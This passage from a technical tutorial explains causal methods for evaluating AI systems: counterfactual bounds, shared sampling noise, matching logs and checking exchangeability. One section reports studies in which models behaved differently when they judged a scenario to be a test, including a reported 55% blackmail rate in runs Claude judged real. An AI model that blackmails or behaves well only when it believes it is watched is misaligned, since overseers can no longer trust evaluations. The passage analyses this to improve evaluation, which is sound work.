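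*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter bounds from another kind of information, covariates, which are characteristics measured for each case. Suppose the evaluator's runs had covered many tasks instead of one, and the agent had acted unsafely only on the one-third of tasks that had no permitted solution. On those tasks, it was unsafe in 90% of runs with the cue and 30% without it. The overall rates are still 30% and 10%. But on the tasks with no permitted solution, at least 20% of runs must be unsafe with or without the cue, since 90% and 30% add up to 120%. The Tian-Pearl formula now gives a range of 67% to 78%, which applies to all the unsafe runs with the cue because no other task produced an unsafe run.

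The 90% also falls to 70%, which is how often a fresh rerun of an unsafe run, on the same task but without the cue, would be safe. The higher figure came from pairing runs on impossible tasks with runs on easy ones, so an evaluator with many tasks should compute these numbers task by task. But once the task and prompt are fixed, the sampler's noise is the only variation left to measure.

An evaluator who has a record of that noise and knows the sampler can fill in the top row of the table. She replays each unsafe run without the cue, using the run's original random numbers, and counts how many become safe. For the three-option agent on Gumbel-max software, about 84% would, and she would not need to assume anything about the pairing. In a long transcript, the share may move towards the figure for fresh reruns as the original and replayed texts become misaligned.

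This figure depends on the sampling software as much as on the model. If a provider replaced its sampler with another that follows the same probabilities, users would see the same rates of unsafe actions, but the counterfactuals would change. That dependence is fine for a question about blame, such as whether the deadline made the difference to this booking on this system. The figure matters less for a question about the model's tendencies, which the rates already answer.

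Without a record, the evaluator has to assume a sampler. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of Gumbel noise partly by precedent, since researchers have modelled human choices as a comparison of noisy scores since the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in 1927. That precedent is a reason to treat Gumbel-max as a convention, but it isn't evidence that a given system used it.

A wrong assumption is hard to notice because averages don't reveal it. Oberst and Sontag compared a learned treatment policy with physicians' decisions in a simulation of patients with sepsis. They split the average difference in outcomes into a counterfactual difference for each recorded patient, so that doctors could review the patients with the largest differences. Under any SCM that reproduces the probabilities, the individual differences average to the correct overall difference, even if the SCM is wrong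 and the doctors are reviewing the wrong patients. Similarly, an evaluator who sorts transcripts into those that a cue caused and those that would have happened anyway could get the average effect right but sort individual transcripts incorrectly.

### Sharing noise to measure an average

For averages the evaluator can choose any pairing she likes, and a good choice saves runs. This is the idea behind coupled generation, in which Corvelo Benz and colleagues give several models the same noise. Take one fixed prompt and two models, A and B, that answer it correctly with probability 0.7 and 0.6. Let R_A and R_B be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean difference is

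E[R_A − R_B] = E[R_A] − E[R_B] = 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1

Each term involves only one model. Sharing the noise changes how the models' answers go together, but each model on its own still samples from its usual probabilities, so the mean difference can't change. The variance can:

Var(R_A − R_B) = Var(R_A) + Var(R_B) − 2 Cov(R_A, R_B) = 0.21 + 0.24 − 2 Cov(R_A, R_B)

With separate noise, the covariance is zero and the variance is 0.45. With shared noise, the covariance is the probability that both models are right, minus 0.42 (0.7 × 0.6). Both can be right at most 60% of the time, which happens when B is never right while A is wrong. The covariance is therefore at most 0.18, and the variance is at least 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09.

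With 100 pairs of answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.067 for separate noise and 0.03 in the best case. A true gap of 0.1 is hard to tell from zero with the larger error and fairly clear with the smaller one. The number of samples needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so comparing these two models could take up to 80% fewer samples. The largest reduction that Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured was 75%.

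The same arithmetic explains why they found almost no saving for very different models. Suppose the prompt is a multiple-choice question that each model answers with a single token from a Gumbel-max sampler. If A and B divide their wrong answers among the options in the same proportions, the variance reaches its minimum of 0.09. But if A's wrong answers all go to one option and B's all go to another, A and B are both right only 48% of the time, the variance is 0.34, and the saving shrinks to about 25%.

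Reusing noise could raise the variance, to as much as 0.69, if the noise that helped one model hurt the other, because the covariance would then be negative. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) gives the same condition for simulations in general, using a simulated economy with learning agents. Running two alternatives from the same random seeds improves the comparison when their outcomes are positively correlated, and does no better than independent runs when they are uncorrelated.

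An evaluator can also share noise between two prompts. In the example with the cue, the variance of the difference is 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30 with separate noise and at best 0.16 with shared noise. That would cut the number of runs needed by almost half, but the saving is smaller in practice because the shared noise stops lining up in long transcripts.

The easiest way for the evaluator to share noise between the two models is to use one seed for every question, but this also links the questions to each other. If a random draw favors the letter B at some step, it favors B in every question whose answer appears at that step. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no sign that questions tended to be right or wrong together in 12 sets of runs where each answer had its own seed. In a run where all questions in a pass shared one seed, they clearly did, and the letter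 of the correct answer explained most of the pattern. Sharing a seed across questions doesn't change each model's expected accuracy, but a standard error that treats the questions as independent will be wrong. The evaluator should therefore give each question its own seed and share that seed only between the models.

Pairing by question is a different and much older way to reduce variance, and it needs no access to the sampler. If both models answer the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores, and the difficulty largely cancels from the difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the usual paired test from two models to any number and tries it on six open models and 1,497 shared questions. Claims that one model outranks another held up only when the analysis both paired the scores by question and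 allowed for the number of comparisons. Sharing noise removes some of the chance variation that remains after pairing, the part that comes from sampling each answer.

Shared token noise is only one way to couple two models. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares a base model with updated versions of it by coupling whole responses. The method draws a response from the base model and keeps it as the updated model's response with a probability that depends on how likely each model was to produce it. Otherwise, it draws a new response from those that the update made more likely. Each model still produces every response with the same probability as when it is sampled alone, and the two models' responses match as often as is mathematically possible.

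Identical responses get the same score, so they cancel out of the difference between the two sets and don't need to be judged. Scoring each distinct response only once already reduces the judging. For two small models, skipping the responses that cancel removed 56% and 90% of the judging that remained.

For estimating averages, this coupling and shared token noise differ only in how much computation they need, but they give different answers about what a single run would have been. For the agent that books flights or misreports arrival times, the rule of Zhang and colleagues gives 67%, while Gumbel-max gives 84%. Their coupling works well for measuring a gap between two models, but no deployed sampler works that way, so a pair of responses from it gives no information about what a particular answer would have been.

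Coupled generation also requires the models to share a vocabulary. If two models split text into different tokens, there is no way to match their noise values. This requirement usually limits the method to models within one family. Question-level pairing still works for models from different developers, and it is the comparison most leaderboards need.

### Whether separate noise distorts rankings

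Shared noise leaves mean scores unchanged, so with enough samples it can't change a ranking by accuracy. But Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that with three or more models, separate and shared noise can produce different rankings by win rate, however many samples the evaluator collects. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's, and here ties don't count as wins. They conclude that the randomness of generation may confound a model's apparent advantage under separate noise.

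Separately drawn noise is not a confounder, because a confounder would have to influence both which model answers and how good the answer is, and the noise doesn't influence which model answers. It adds chance variation, which shrinks as the sample grows. The disagreement between the rankings doesn't shrink, so it must come from what the win rates measure.

A small example shows how. Model X and an exact copy of it answer a question correctly 60% of the time. Model Z manages only 50%, and it is so different from X that sharing noise has no effect on how their answers go together. A model wins a comparison when it is right and the other is wrong. The average win rates against the other two models are:

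| | Accuracy | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 27% | 15% |
| Copy of X | 60% | 27% | 15% |
| Z | 50% | 20% | 20% |

With shared noise, the least accurate model, Z, ranks first. X and its copy now tie whenever they are compared, so each has fewer wins, while Z has no similar model in the pool and keeps all its wins. If any ranking here is misleading, it is the one from shared noise.

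Subtracting losses from wins removes the problem. X beats Z in 30% of comparisons and loses in 20%, a net lead of 10 points under either kind of noise. When answers are simply right or wrong, the net lead always equals the difference in accuracy, because comparisons in which both are right count as neither wins nor losses. The difference in accuracy doesn't depend on the pairing, so the net lead doesn't either.

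With graded answers, such as a judge's preferences, even net wins can depend on how the two models' noise is paired. Suppose two models each score 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. If their noise is separate, each wins a third of the time. But if the second model scores 2 whenever the first scores 1, 3 whenever the first scores 2, and 1 whenever the first scores 3, the second model wins two comparisons out of three, even though their average scores are still identical.

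Corvelo Benz and colleagues are right about individual wins. With separate noise, X beats its own copy 24% of the time, and it would be a mistake to take one of those wins as a sign that X is the better model. A model can't beat its own copy when the noise is shared, so each win reflects some difference between the models. But users get separate noise, so an evaluator who publishes win rates should say which kind of noise she used and also report ties and mean scores.

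## Finding or writing a comparison case

Sometimes an evaluator can neither replay a run nor start it again. The company may have retired the agents, or the agents may have worked on live customer accounts. She then has to search the logs for a matched proxy, a recorded case that resembles the one she can't produce.

Suppose the logs cover 200 tasks. Agents with a search tool completed 80 of their 100 tasks, and agents without it completed 50 of theirs. The tool seems to add 30 percentage points. But the company gave the tool first to a department with mostly easy work, so the two groups had different tasks:

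| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 100 |
| Without the tool | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 50 of 100 |

### Matching logged runs

Matching takes six steps.

1. State the target quantity. Here it is the tool's average effect on success over all 200 tasks. She could instead ask about only the 100 tasks where agents had the tool. The choice matters when the effect varies. If the tool added 20 points on hard tasks and nothing on easy ones, the effect would be 10 points over all the tasks but only 4 over the tasks done with the tool.
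2. Draw the assumed causal graph. Difficulty has an arrow to the tool, because of how the company introduced it, and another to success. The tool may also have an arrow to success, and the size of that effect is what she wants to know. The arrows come from her knowledge of the company, since the logs alone can't establish them.
3. Choose the features to match on. In this graph, difficulty is the only one she needs.
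4. Find the matches. She pairs each run with the tool with a run without it on a task of the same difficulty, and does the same in the other direction. There are 80 easy runs with the tool and only 20 without it, so each of the 20 has to stand in for four.
5. Check the balance. Before matching, 80% of the tasks with the tool were easy, compared with 20% of those without it. After matching, the share is 50% on both sides. With many features or approximate matches, some imbalance usually remains, and she should look for it before she looks at the outcomes, so that the results can't influence her choice of matches.
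6. Average the differences. Success rates are 90% on both sides for easy tasks and 40% on both sides for hard ones, so the matched difference is zero.

A single pair can mislead an evaluator, just as a single rerun can, because two independent runs that each have a 40% chance of success will end differently 48% of the time.

She can also get the matched difference without forming pairs, by using the back-door adjustment formula:

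P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here x is whether the agent has the tool, y is success and z is difficulty. The formula weights the success rate at each level of difficulty by that level's share of all the tasks. Half of the 200 tasks are easy, so the result with the tool is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the result without it is the same. The raw success rate of 80% uses the same two rates but weights them by the shares of easy and hard tasks that the agents with the tool got: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.80.

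The formula gives the right answer if the chosen features meet Pearl's back-door criterion. The criterion requires that the treatment not affect any of the features, directly or indirectly, and that the features together block every path between the treatment and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. In the example, the only such path runs from the tool back to difficulty and on to success.

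Matching on more features can make a comparison worse. Suppose the tool helps agents find the right document, and finding it helps them succeed. Finding the document is then a mediator, a step on the causal path from the tool to success. If the evaluator compares only runs that match on whether the agent found the document, she removes that benefit from her estimate.

A collider, a common effect of two other variables, causes a different problem. Suppose the company kept a log only if the agent had used the tool or had failed. Every log without tool use would then be a failure, and a useless tool would appear to raise the success rate from zero to 80% (or, on hard tasks, from zero to 40%). Leaving out a real confounder is just as harmful, and the balance check won't reveal one that nobody recorded.

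### When the missing case is a text

In many evaluations, the system is still available but an input is missing. Suppose a model predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, and an evaluator wants to know how much one customer's complaint about the service lowers its prediction. She can run the model on any review, but she doesn't have the one this customer would have written if the service had been good. She can search for a similar review that praises the service or have a language model write one.

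Gat, Calderon and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (2023). They used CEBaB (Abraham and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of OpenTable restaurant reviews that human annotators edited to change one of four aspects: food, service, ambiance or noise. The reference effect is the model's prediction for the human edit minus its prediction for the original review. Each method replaces the human edit with its own comparison case, and its error is the distance between its estimated effect and the reference effect.

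In the causal graph, the unobserved state of the restaurant influences all four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise), since a place with good food often has good service too. The aspects in turn influence the text of the review and the customer's star rating. To isolate the effect of service, an evaluator has to match on the other three aspects but must not match on the star rating, because it is a collider. If one review praises the service and another complains about it, but both give the same rating, the first probably describes worse food.

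Three aspects are easy to match on, but two reviews can agree on all of them and still differ in length, style and detail. Gat and colleagues therefore trained a network to turn each review into a list of numbers, so that good stand-ins for a review end up close to it. For a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, the training used four kinds of text:

- a version by ChatGPT in which the waiter is friendly and nothing else changes,
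- a different customer's review with good service and the same values for the other aspects,
- a faulty edit that changes the wrong aspect, for instance by dropping the decor and keeping the rude waiter, and
- a review whose other aspects don't match.

The network learns to rank them in this order, from closest to farthest. To find a match, the method searches the reviews that have the desired value for service and takes the one closest to the original. It needs ChatGPT only during training.

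They tested the methods on five models, from the small classifier DistilBERT to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and on 24 kinds of change. The errors below average three measures of distance, and lower is better:

| Source of the stand-in | Error with one stand-in | Error with the average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Written by T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Written by ChatGPT, given three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
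| Written by ChatGPT, given no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Closest review in the learned space | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review that agrees on the other three aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Review with the closest propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Written stand-ins were clearly better than found ones, but much slower. Estimating the effect for 100 reviews took about 245 seconds with ChatGPT and 84 with T5, but 0.27 seconds with the learned matcher. The difference matters much more for explaining millions of predictions than for investigating a few hundred.

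The propensity score in the last row is the estimated probability that a case received the treatment, given its features. It is a standard tool for matching patients, but it probably did badly here because the text reveals the treatment. A review that complains about the service gets a score near zero, and the only good-service reviews with similar scores are those in which the good service is hard to detect.

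Averaging over several matches reduced the error of every method. The average of ten random reviews was almost as accurate as the single best match in the learned space, which suggests that much of the error in a single match is due to chance. The learned matcher's error fell until about 20 matches were averaged, then rose because the later matches were less similar to the original.

The matcher's error also depends on what is in the pool. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, the error fell to 0.09. So the matcher can find a nearly perfect stand-in when there is one, but a pool of ordinary reviews rarely contains one.

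They also prove that approximate counterfactuals are "order-faithful", meaning that if a method of this kind estimates on average that service has a larger effect than noise, it really does. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the stand-ins' errors average out to zero. Averaging ten edits reduces random error, but it can't remove an error that all ten share, such as making the whole review more cheerful when the instruction was only to improve the service.

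### Reference texts from a structural model

CEBaB can't reveal such a habit if the human editors share it. The human edits are stand-ins too, because nobody knows what the customer would have written after a better evening. Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark from tweets, with GPT-4 writing the reference texts. Written stand-ins did best again, but a language model had written those too.

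*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by generating the original texts from an SCM. Its three datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, medical forum posts and personal statements from job applicants. Equations with recorded noise first set the facts about a person, such as age, education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes the text from those facts, a persona (some personal background) and a template based on the structure of a real text or interview.

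To produce the counterfactual, they keep the noise, persona and template, change one fact, recompute every fact that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. They run GPT-4o at temperature zero because they could not record or reuse its sampling noise. Variety comes from the persona and template instead of sampling.

The ranking reversed on this benchmark. Averaged over five models and three datasets, written stand-ins had an error of 0.55, while the five matching methods ranged from 0.34 to 0.51. Toker and colleagues also measured how often each method ordered two effects correctly. The best matching method scored 0.74, while written stand-ins scored 0.49, about the same as chance.

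Their explanation is that people and language models both change as little as possible when they edit, so CEBaB rewarded language models for imitating human editors. In an SCM, one change can have many consequences. In the job applications, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the applicant's quality rating. The counterfactual for a changed gender may therefore include a different career. A found match comes from the same process as the original, so its career is one that the process could have produced, which isn't guaranteed for a career written by an editing model.

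Gat and colleagues had already seen this difficulty in a small example. A patient writes about a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and the cough may be causing the sore throat. Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite the text with a milder cough but the same loss of taste, and told it that a cough could affect the throat. One rewrite left the sore throat largely as it was, and another made it milder. Both outcomes are possible, but nothing ensures that GPT-4 produces them in the right proportions.

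The two benchmarks also target different effects. LIBERTy measures the total effect of a change, but an evaluator who suspects a hiring model of bias often wants the direct effect, meaning how the model's rating would change if the applicant's gender were different but their career were the same. The right comparison for that effect is a minimal edit, not a matched applicant with a different career. The reversal is therefore a reason to choose the target effect before choosing a comparison, but it is weaker evidence that matching is better in general. LIBERTy also gives matching an advantage that real logs may not, because GPT-4o wrote both the candidates and the reference texts from the same kinds of templates.

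There is also reason for caution about the best matcher, which compares texts using a network trained to predict the outcome label, such as the disease or the applicant's quality. On CEBaB, a matcher of this kind did no better than picking a random review. In LIBERTy, the best matcher's error was 0.16 when the model under study was DeBERTa, a small network trained on the same prediction task. For GPT-4o, which had no such training, the error was 0.48, not far below the 0.52 and 0.53 of the next best matchers. Part of the matcher's lead probably comes from its resemblance to some of the models it was used to explain.

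Evaluators can also use pairs from an SCM to measure a model's behavior directly, by running the model on both texts. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o reacted little to changes in race, gender or age, and suggest that its later training reduced these reactions. This fits the results for the job applications, but in the nurse interviews GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than any of the other four models did.

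### Keeping the background facts

A language model that writes a comparison text can also change too much. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) uses an old example from philosophy to distinguish two meanings of a request for an altered text. In the example, a text reports that Oswald shot Kennedy, that he probably acted alone and that Kennedy died, and the request is to alter it for the case where Oswald didn't shoot him.

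Associational generation produces a text that fits the changed condition. In the Kennedy example, it draws from P(T | A = 0, B = 0), where T is the text, A = 0 means that Oswald doesn't shoot and B = 0 means that Kennedy dies. We keep only the fact that Kennedy died. The background can change freely to make the story likely, so a second gunman may appear.

If we instead start from the events as reported and suppose that something had stopped Oswald, Kennedy lives, because there was no second gunman. This is counterfactual editing, which applies Pearl's three-step procedure to prose. It keeps the original background facts and changes only what follows from the intervention. The result is a draw from P(T_{A=0} | A = 1, B = 0, C = 0), where C = 0 means that nobody else shoots.

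The difference matters whenever an evaluator has a model write her comparison case. Suppose she asks it to rewrite the request to the Tokyo travel agent as if there were no hurry. Relaxed travelers tend to have flexible plans, so the model might also move the arrival time or drop the rule against flying. The new prompt would read naturally, but it would bring back the confounder she was trying to remove, because any change in the agent's behavior could come from the easier task.

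Recent models make this kind of mistake. In one scenario, a surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules surgery. When asked what would have happened if the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy instead, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the bone was intact. The surgeon's recommendation can't mend a fracture, even though physiotherapy is a more usual treatment for an intact bone. In another scenario, a professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on the way to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked to suppose that he had played music that night, Gemini 3.1 Pro described a clear sky.

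The full benchmark has 2,377 scenarios, averaging 38 words. For each one, Raghavan and colleagues list the facts that should stay the same and those that should change, and an edit passes only if it gets all of them right. GPT-5.4 Pro passed 55.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%. Gemma, a much smaller open model with 27 billion parameters, reached 48.5%. The most common error was changing something the intervention could not have affected.

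These scores are probably too low. Claude Opus 4.7 did the grading, and Raghavan and colleagues compared its verdicts on 100 edits from one model with the majority view of three human experts. Their agreement figures imply that a majority of the experts accepted 67 edits, while Claude accepted 48. The experts also found the task difficult, and all three agreed on only 65 edits.

Some of the failures may also come from ambiguity in the question. In one scenario, steel with too much carbon becomes brittle and breaks in the forge, and the model has to rewrite the text as if the steel had not broken. Claude lowered the carbon content. Under Pearl's definition that is an error, because an intervention on an effect does not change its causes. But many people would think they were being asked how the break could have been prevented, and lowering the carbon content is a sensible answer to that question.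 Raghavan and colleagues phrased each request in three ways and got similar scores, which they take as evidence that the models had understood the question. However, all three phrasings are ambiguous in this way.

An evaluator can avoid much of the trouble by changing a cause rather than an outcome and naming the facts that must stay fixed. The prompts in CoBe deliberately leave those facts out, since the benchmark tests how a model responds when an ordinary user asks. Gat and colleagues told the model which aspects to hold fixed. Before training their matcher, they also used classifiers to discard any edit that had changed another aspect by mistake. When they skipped this check, the matcher learned to rank faulty edits above valid matches.

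An evaluator can check a rewritten agent prompt by listing the task, rules, available tools and deadline in both versions and confirming that only the intended item has changed. The wording will still differ somewhat, so she also needs to know how much a paraphrase alone would change the agent's behavior.

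## The conditions a matched comparison must meet, and how to check them

The matched comparison of the search-tool logs gave a difference of zero. We can conclude that the tool had no effect only if four conditions hold:

- Exchangeability: among tasks of the same difficulty, the agents with the tool and the agents without it would have done equally well, on average, under the same treatment.
- A well-defined treatment: "the search tool" was the same thing in every run that had it.
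- Overlap: at each level of difficulty, some agents had the tool and others didn't.
- No interference: giving one agent the tool didn't change another agent's results.

The evaluator can check overlap in her data. She can only partly test for interference and for changes in the treatment. She has to argue for exchangeability, using what she knows about how the company handed out the tool.

### Exchangeability

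Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, write this condition as

W ⊥ (Y(1), Y(0)) | X

where W is the treatment and X stands for the recorded features. Among cases with the same features, knowing which treatment a case received tells us nothing about its potential outcomes. Since we see only one of those outcomes, the data can't confirm this. Cinelli and colleagues call such assumptions "by their nature untestable".

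Logs of ordinary use often break the condition because users choose the model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and rates its summaries highly. Suppose that 80% of readers like long summaries and 20% like short ones, and that they rate a summary 0.9 if it has the length they like and 0.5 if it doesn't. Model A writes long summaries and model B writes short ones. If all readers pick the model that suits them, both models average 0.9 in the logs. If the evaluator assigned the models at random, A would average 0.82 and B 0.58. Matching on the document wouldn't help, because nobody recorded the readers' tastes.

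Jin and Syrgkanis avoid this problem by estimating outputs and scores separately. They rerun each model on stored inputs to find out what it would write, and they use a small experiment that assigns models at random to find out how users would score a given output. The value of model a for input x is then the average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that a produces, where r(x, m) is the average score that output m received in the experiment. The large log makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate is valid without it. The method assumes that a model's output depends only on the stored input. This is reasonable for a single answer, but in a longer conversation the user's replies also affect what the model writes.

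An evaluator who can't randomize has to look at how the treatment was assigned. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run human uplift studies, trials that measure how much access to AI improves people's performance. One said phased roll-outs were a neglected source of evidence. Early and late users may well be exchangeable if server capacity determines who gets a new model first, but they are not if the company starts with its keenest customers.

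### A well-defined treatment

Another researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was preparing a cybersecurity study when the model began refusing more requests. Its name stayed the same, but the team could no longer get the earlier version. If this had happened during a three-month study, "access to the model" would have meant access to different versions for different participants.

How much an update harms the comparison depends on who gets which version. If the update reaches everyone in the AI group at the same point in their work, the comparison with the control group is still valid, but it measures the effect of a changing system. An evaluator who compares March logs without a tool to June logs with it can't separate the tool's effect from that of any update in between.

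She can avoid most of this by fixing the model version and recording its identifier. If the provider offers neither fixed versions nor identifiers, she can rerun the same prompts every day of the study. A larger shift in the answers than chance would produce reveals an update, but steady answers don't rule out a change that the prompts don't test.

The control condition needs a definition too. Programmers without an AI assistant still have autocomplete, and one interviewee noted that the measured benefit is always relative to what the control group has. Prompt edits raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because a sentence that adds a deadline usually changes the tone too.

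### Overlap

Overlap requires that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each treatment, or 0 < P(W = 1 | X) < 1. A company that sends all its long coding tasks to a larger model violates overlap, because its logs contain no long tasks done by the smaller model. The restaurant reviews used by Gat and colleagues come close to violating it, because their text nearly reveals the treatment.

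The evaluator can check overlap by counting the runs in each combination of treatment and difficulty. In the search-tool logs, the smallest combination had 20 runs, which is enough for a rough comparison. With many features, she can estimate each case's propensity score and look for values near zero or one. If some cases have no counterpart, she can drop them and narrow the claim to the rest. Alternatively, she can use a statistical model to extrapolate from the other cases, but then the answer for the unmatched cases comes from the model rather than from matched cases.

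Matching on more confounders makes exchangeability easier to defend but overlap harder to achieve. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of task, and 200 runs cannot cover most of them.

### No interference

In human uplift studies, Paskov and colleagues distinguish spillovers, where people with AI access share what they learn, from contamination, where members of the control group use AI themselves. Both usually make the effect look smaller. Suppose AI access raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it with the same benefit. The control group then succeeds 45% of the time, and the measured effect is 15 points instead of 20.

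The interviewees suggested monitoring the control group, giving it laptops that block AI sites, and offering an amnesty at the end so that participants admit any AI use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends limiting spillovers by randomizing at the level where people influence each other, for instance assigning whole classes instead of individual students.

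A researcher can also test for spillovers by varying the share of people with AI access from team to team. If people without access do better in teams where more of their colleagues have it, there is interference. She still has to argue that access in one team doesn't affect people in another.

Agents interfere with each other when they write to the same code repository or compete for the same seats on a booking site. The evaluator can check for this by giving each agent its own copy of the environment and seeing whether the results change. This check doesn't work when the cases are examples in one training run, because they all shape the same model.

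### Groups formed after the treatment

Even when all four conditions hold, an evaluator can spoil the comparison by sorting the runs into groups afterwards. If the treatment can change which group a run falls into, or if what happens during the run determines its group, the groups are no longer alike apart from the treatment.

Evaluators run into this problem when they study test awareness. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and evaluators want to know whether this makes them behave better. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude had to decide whether the scenario was real or a test before acting. It behaved better in the runs where it called the scenario a test. According to thezvi's blog post *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, which reports the figures second-hand, Claude used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded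 that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was an evaluation.

Nobody assigned the model's conclusions about whether it was being tested, so a gap in misbehavior between runs that mention a test and runs that don't isn't necessarily an effect of those conclusions. Suppose the model reasons carefully in 50 of 100 runs. It mentions that the situation looks like a test in 30 of the careful runs and 10 of the careless ones. It misbehaves in 10% of careful runs and 50% of careless runs, whether or not it mentions a test. The misbehavior rate is then 20% among runs that mention a test (8 of 40) and 37% among the others (22 of 60), even though mentioning a test had no effect on misbehavior.

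To measure a cue's effect, the evaluator has to assign the cue. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, reports somewhat less bias in runs where the model mentioned being evaluated than in the rest. When the researchers instead began every prompt for the same task with a note that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behavior, the bias fell greatly for almost all the models they tried. Sorting runs by whether the model mentioned being evaluated would have led an evaluator to expect a much smaller effect than the note had.

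The researchers infer that hidden test awareness probably didn't cause the original bias, because a model that already believed it was being tested would not have reacted to the note. The reaction rules out prior certainty, but a model with a mild suspicion could still have reacted. Besides informing the model that it is in a test, the note also draws attention to the model's behavior.

Other researchers have changed test awareness more directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts that Abdelnabi and Salem steered models' internal activations towards or away from test awareness, and that the size and direction of the resulting shift in safety-relevant behavior varied from model to model. Schoen and colleagues inserted test-aware reasoning into a model's chain of thought, or removed it, and the rate of covert actions changed.

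Results are mixed on whether evaluation awareness that a model puts into words affects its behavior. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that it had little causal effect on the benchmark behavior of open-weight reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised refusal rates in Kimi K2.5. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an effect found in one model holds for another.

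Filtering transcripts can distort a comparison as much as sorting them can. Evaluators often discard transcripts in which the model mentions a test, hoping to keep only natural behavior. Suppose an experiment randomly assigns deadline pressure to half of 200 runs, and the pressure has no effect on safety. In each group of 100, 50 careful runs are all safe, and 20 of the 50 careless runs are unsafe. But the urgent prompt looks artificial, and in 30 of the careful runs that receive it, the model mentions a test. Discarding those 30 leaves 20 unsafe runs out of 70, or 29%, compared with 20% in the control group, a nine-point difference caused entirely by the filter.

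A filter can distort a comparison more when it removes more runs. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares cues in the user's message with cues in a tool's output. The filter removed 2.7% of the user-message transcripts and 0.9% of the tool-output transcripts. For a yes-or-no outcome, these removals can shift the difference between the groups by at most 3.6 percentage points. The researchers also reported the result without the filter, and it was almost the same.

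Finding no remarks about tests in a transcript doesn't prove that the model believed the situation was real. Anthropic says on its Alignment Science Blog that it chose its main case studies from transcripts with no such remarks, but that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. This selection is reasonable for case studies, since they show what a model can do, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how often the model does it.

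### When a score can stand in for the outcome that matters

A comparison can meet all the conditions above and still measure the wrong outcome. Evaluators often use a benchmark score, a judge model's verdict or a simulated user's click in place of the outcome they care about, such as whether real users get their problems solved. Medical statisticians call such a substitute a surrogate.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, apply the theory of surrogates to experiments in which a language model plays the users. (An A/B test shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results.) They don't require simulated users to behave like real ones. They require two weaker assumptions:

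- Surrogacy: among people with the same features and the same simulated outcome, the treatment makes no further difference to the real outcome. In symbols, Y ⊥ W | X, Y*, where Y is the real outcome and Y* the simulated one.
- Comparability: the relation between simulated and real outcomes is the same in the new experiment as in the data used to learn it, and the two cover the same range of cases.

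The researcher first needs an experiment on real people for which she also has simulated outcomes. From it she learns the calibration function μ(x, y*), the average real outcome for people with features x and simulated outcome y*. She then runs the new experiment on simulated users only, converts each simulated outcome with μ, and takes the difference between the two groups:

effect = E[μ(X, Y*) | W = 1] − E[μ(X, Y*) | W = 0]

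Since a single simulated answer is noisy, and the noise shrinks the estimated effect towards zero, she should average several answers for each case.

Persson and colleagues tried this on headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. In 417 of them, one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Questions lowered the share of real visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predicted click rates showed a drop of 0.045 points, 39% of the real effect. Two flexible calibration methods raised the estimated drop to 0.079 and 0.072 points. The researchers say this closes the gap because the remaining difference is within sampling error, but the calibrated estimates still recover only about two thirds of the effect.

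They also offer a test of surrogacy. In each group of a past experiment, the real outcomes should equal the calibrated predictions on average. A simple linear calibration failed this test and the two flexible ones passed. But passing on past treatments doesn't guarantee passing on a new one, which may affect people in ways the simulated users miss.

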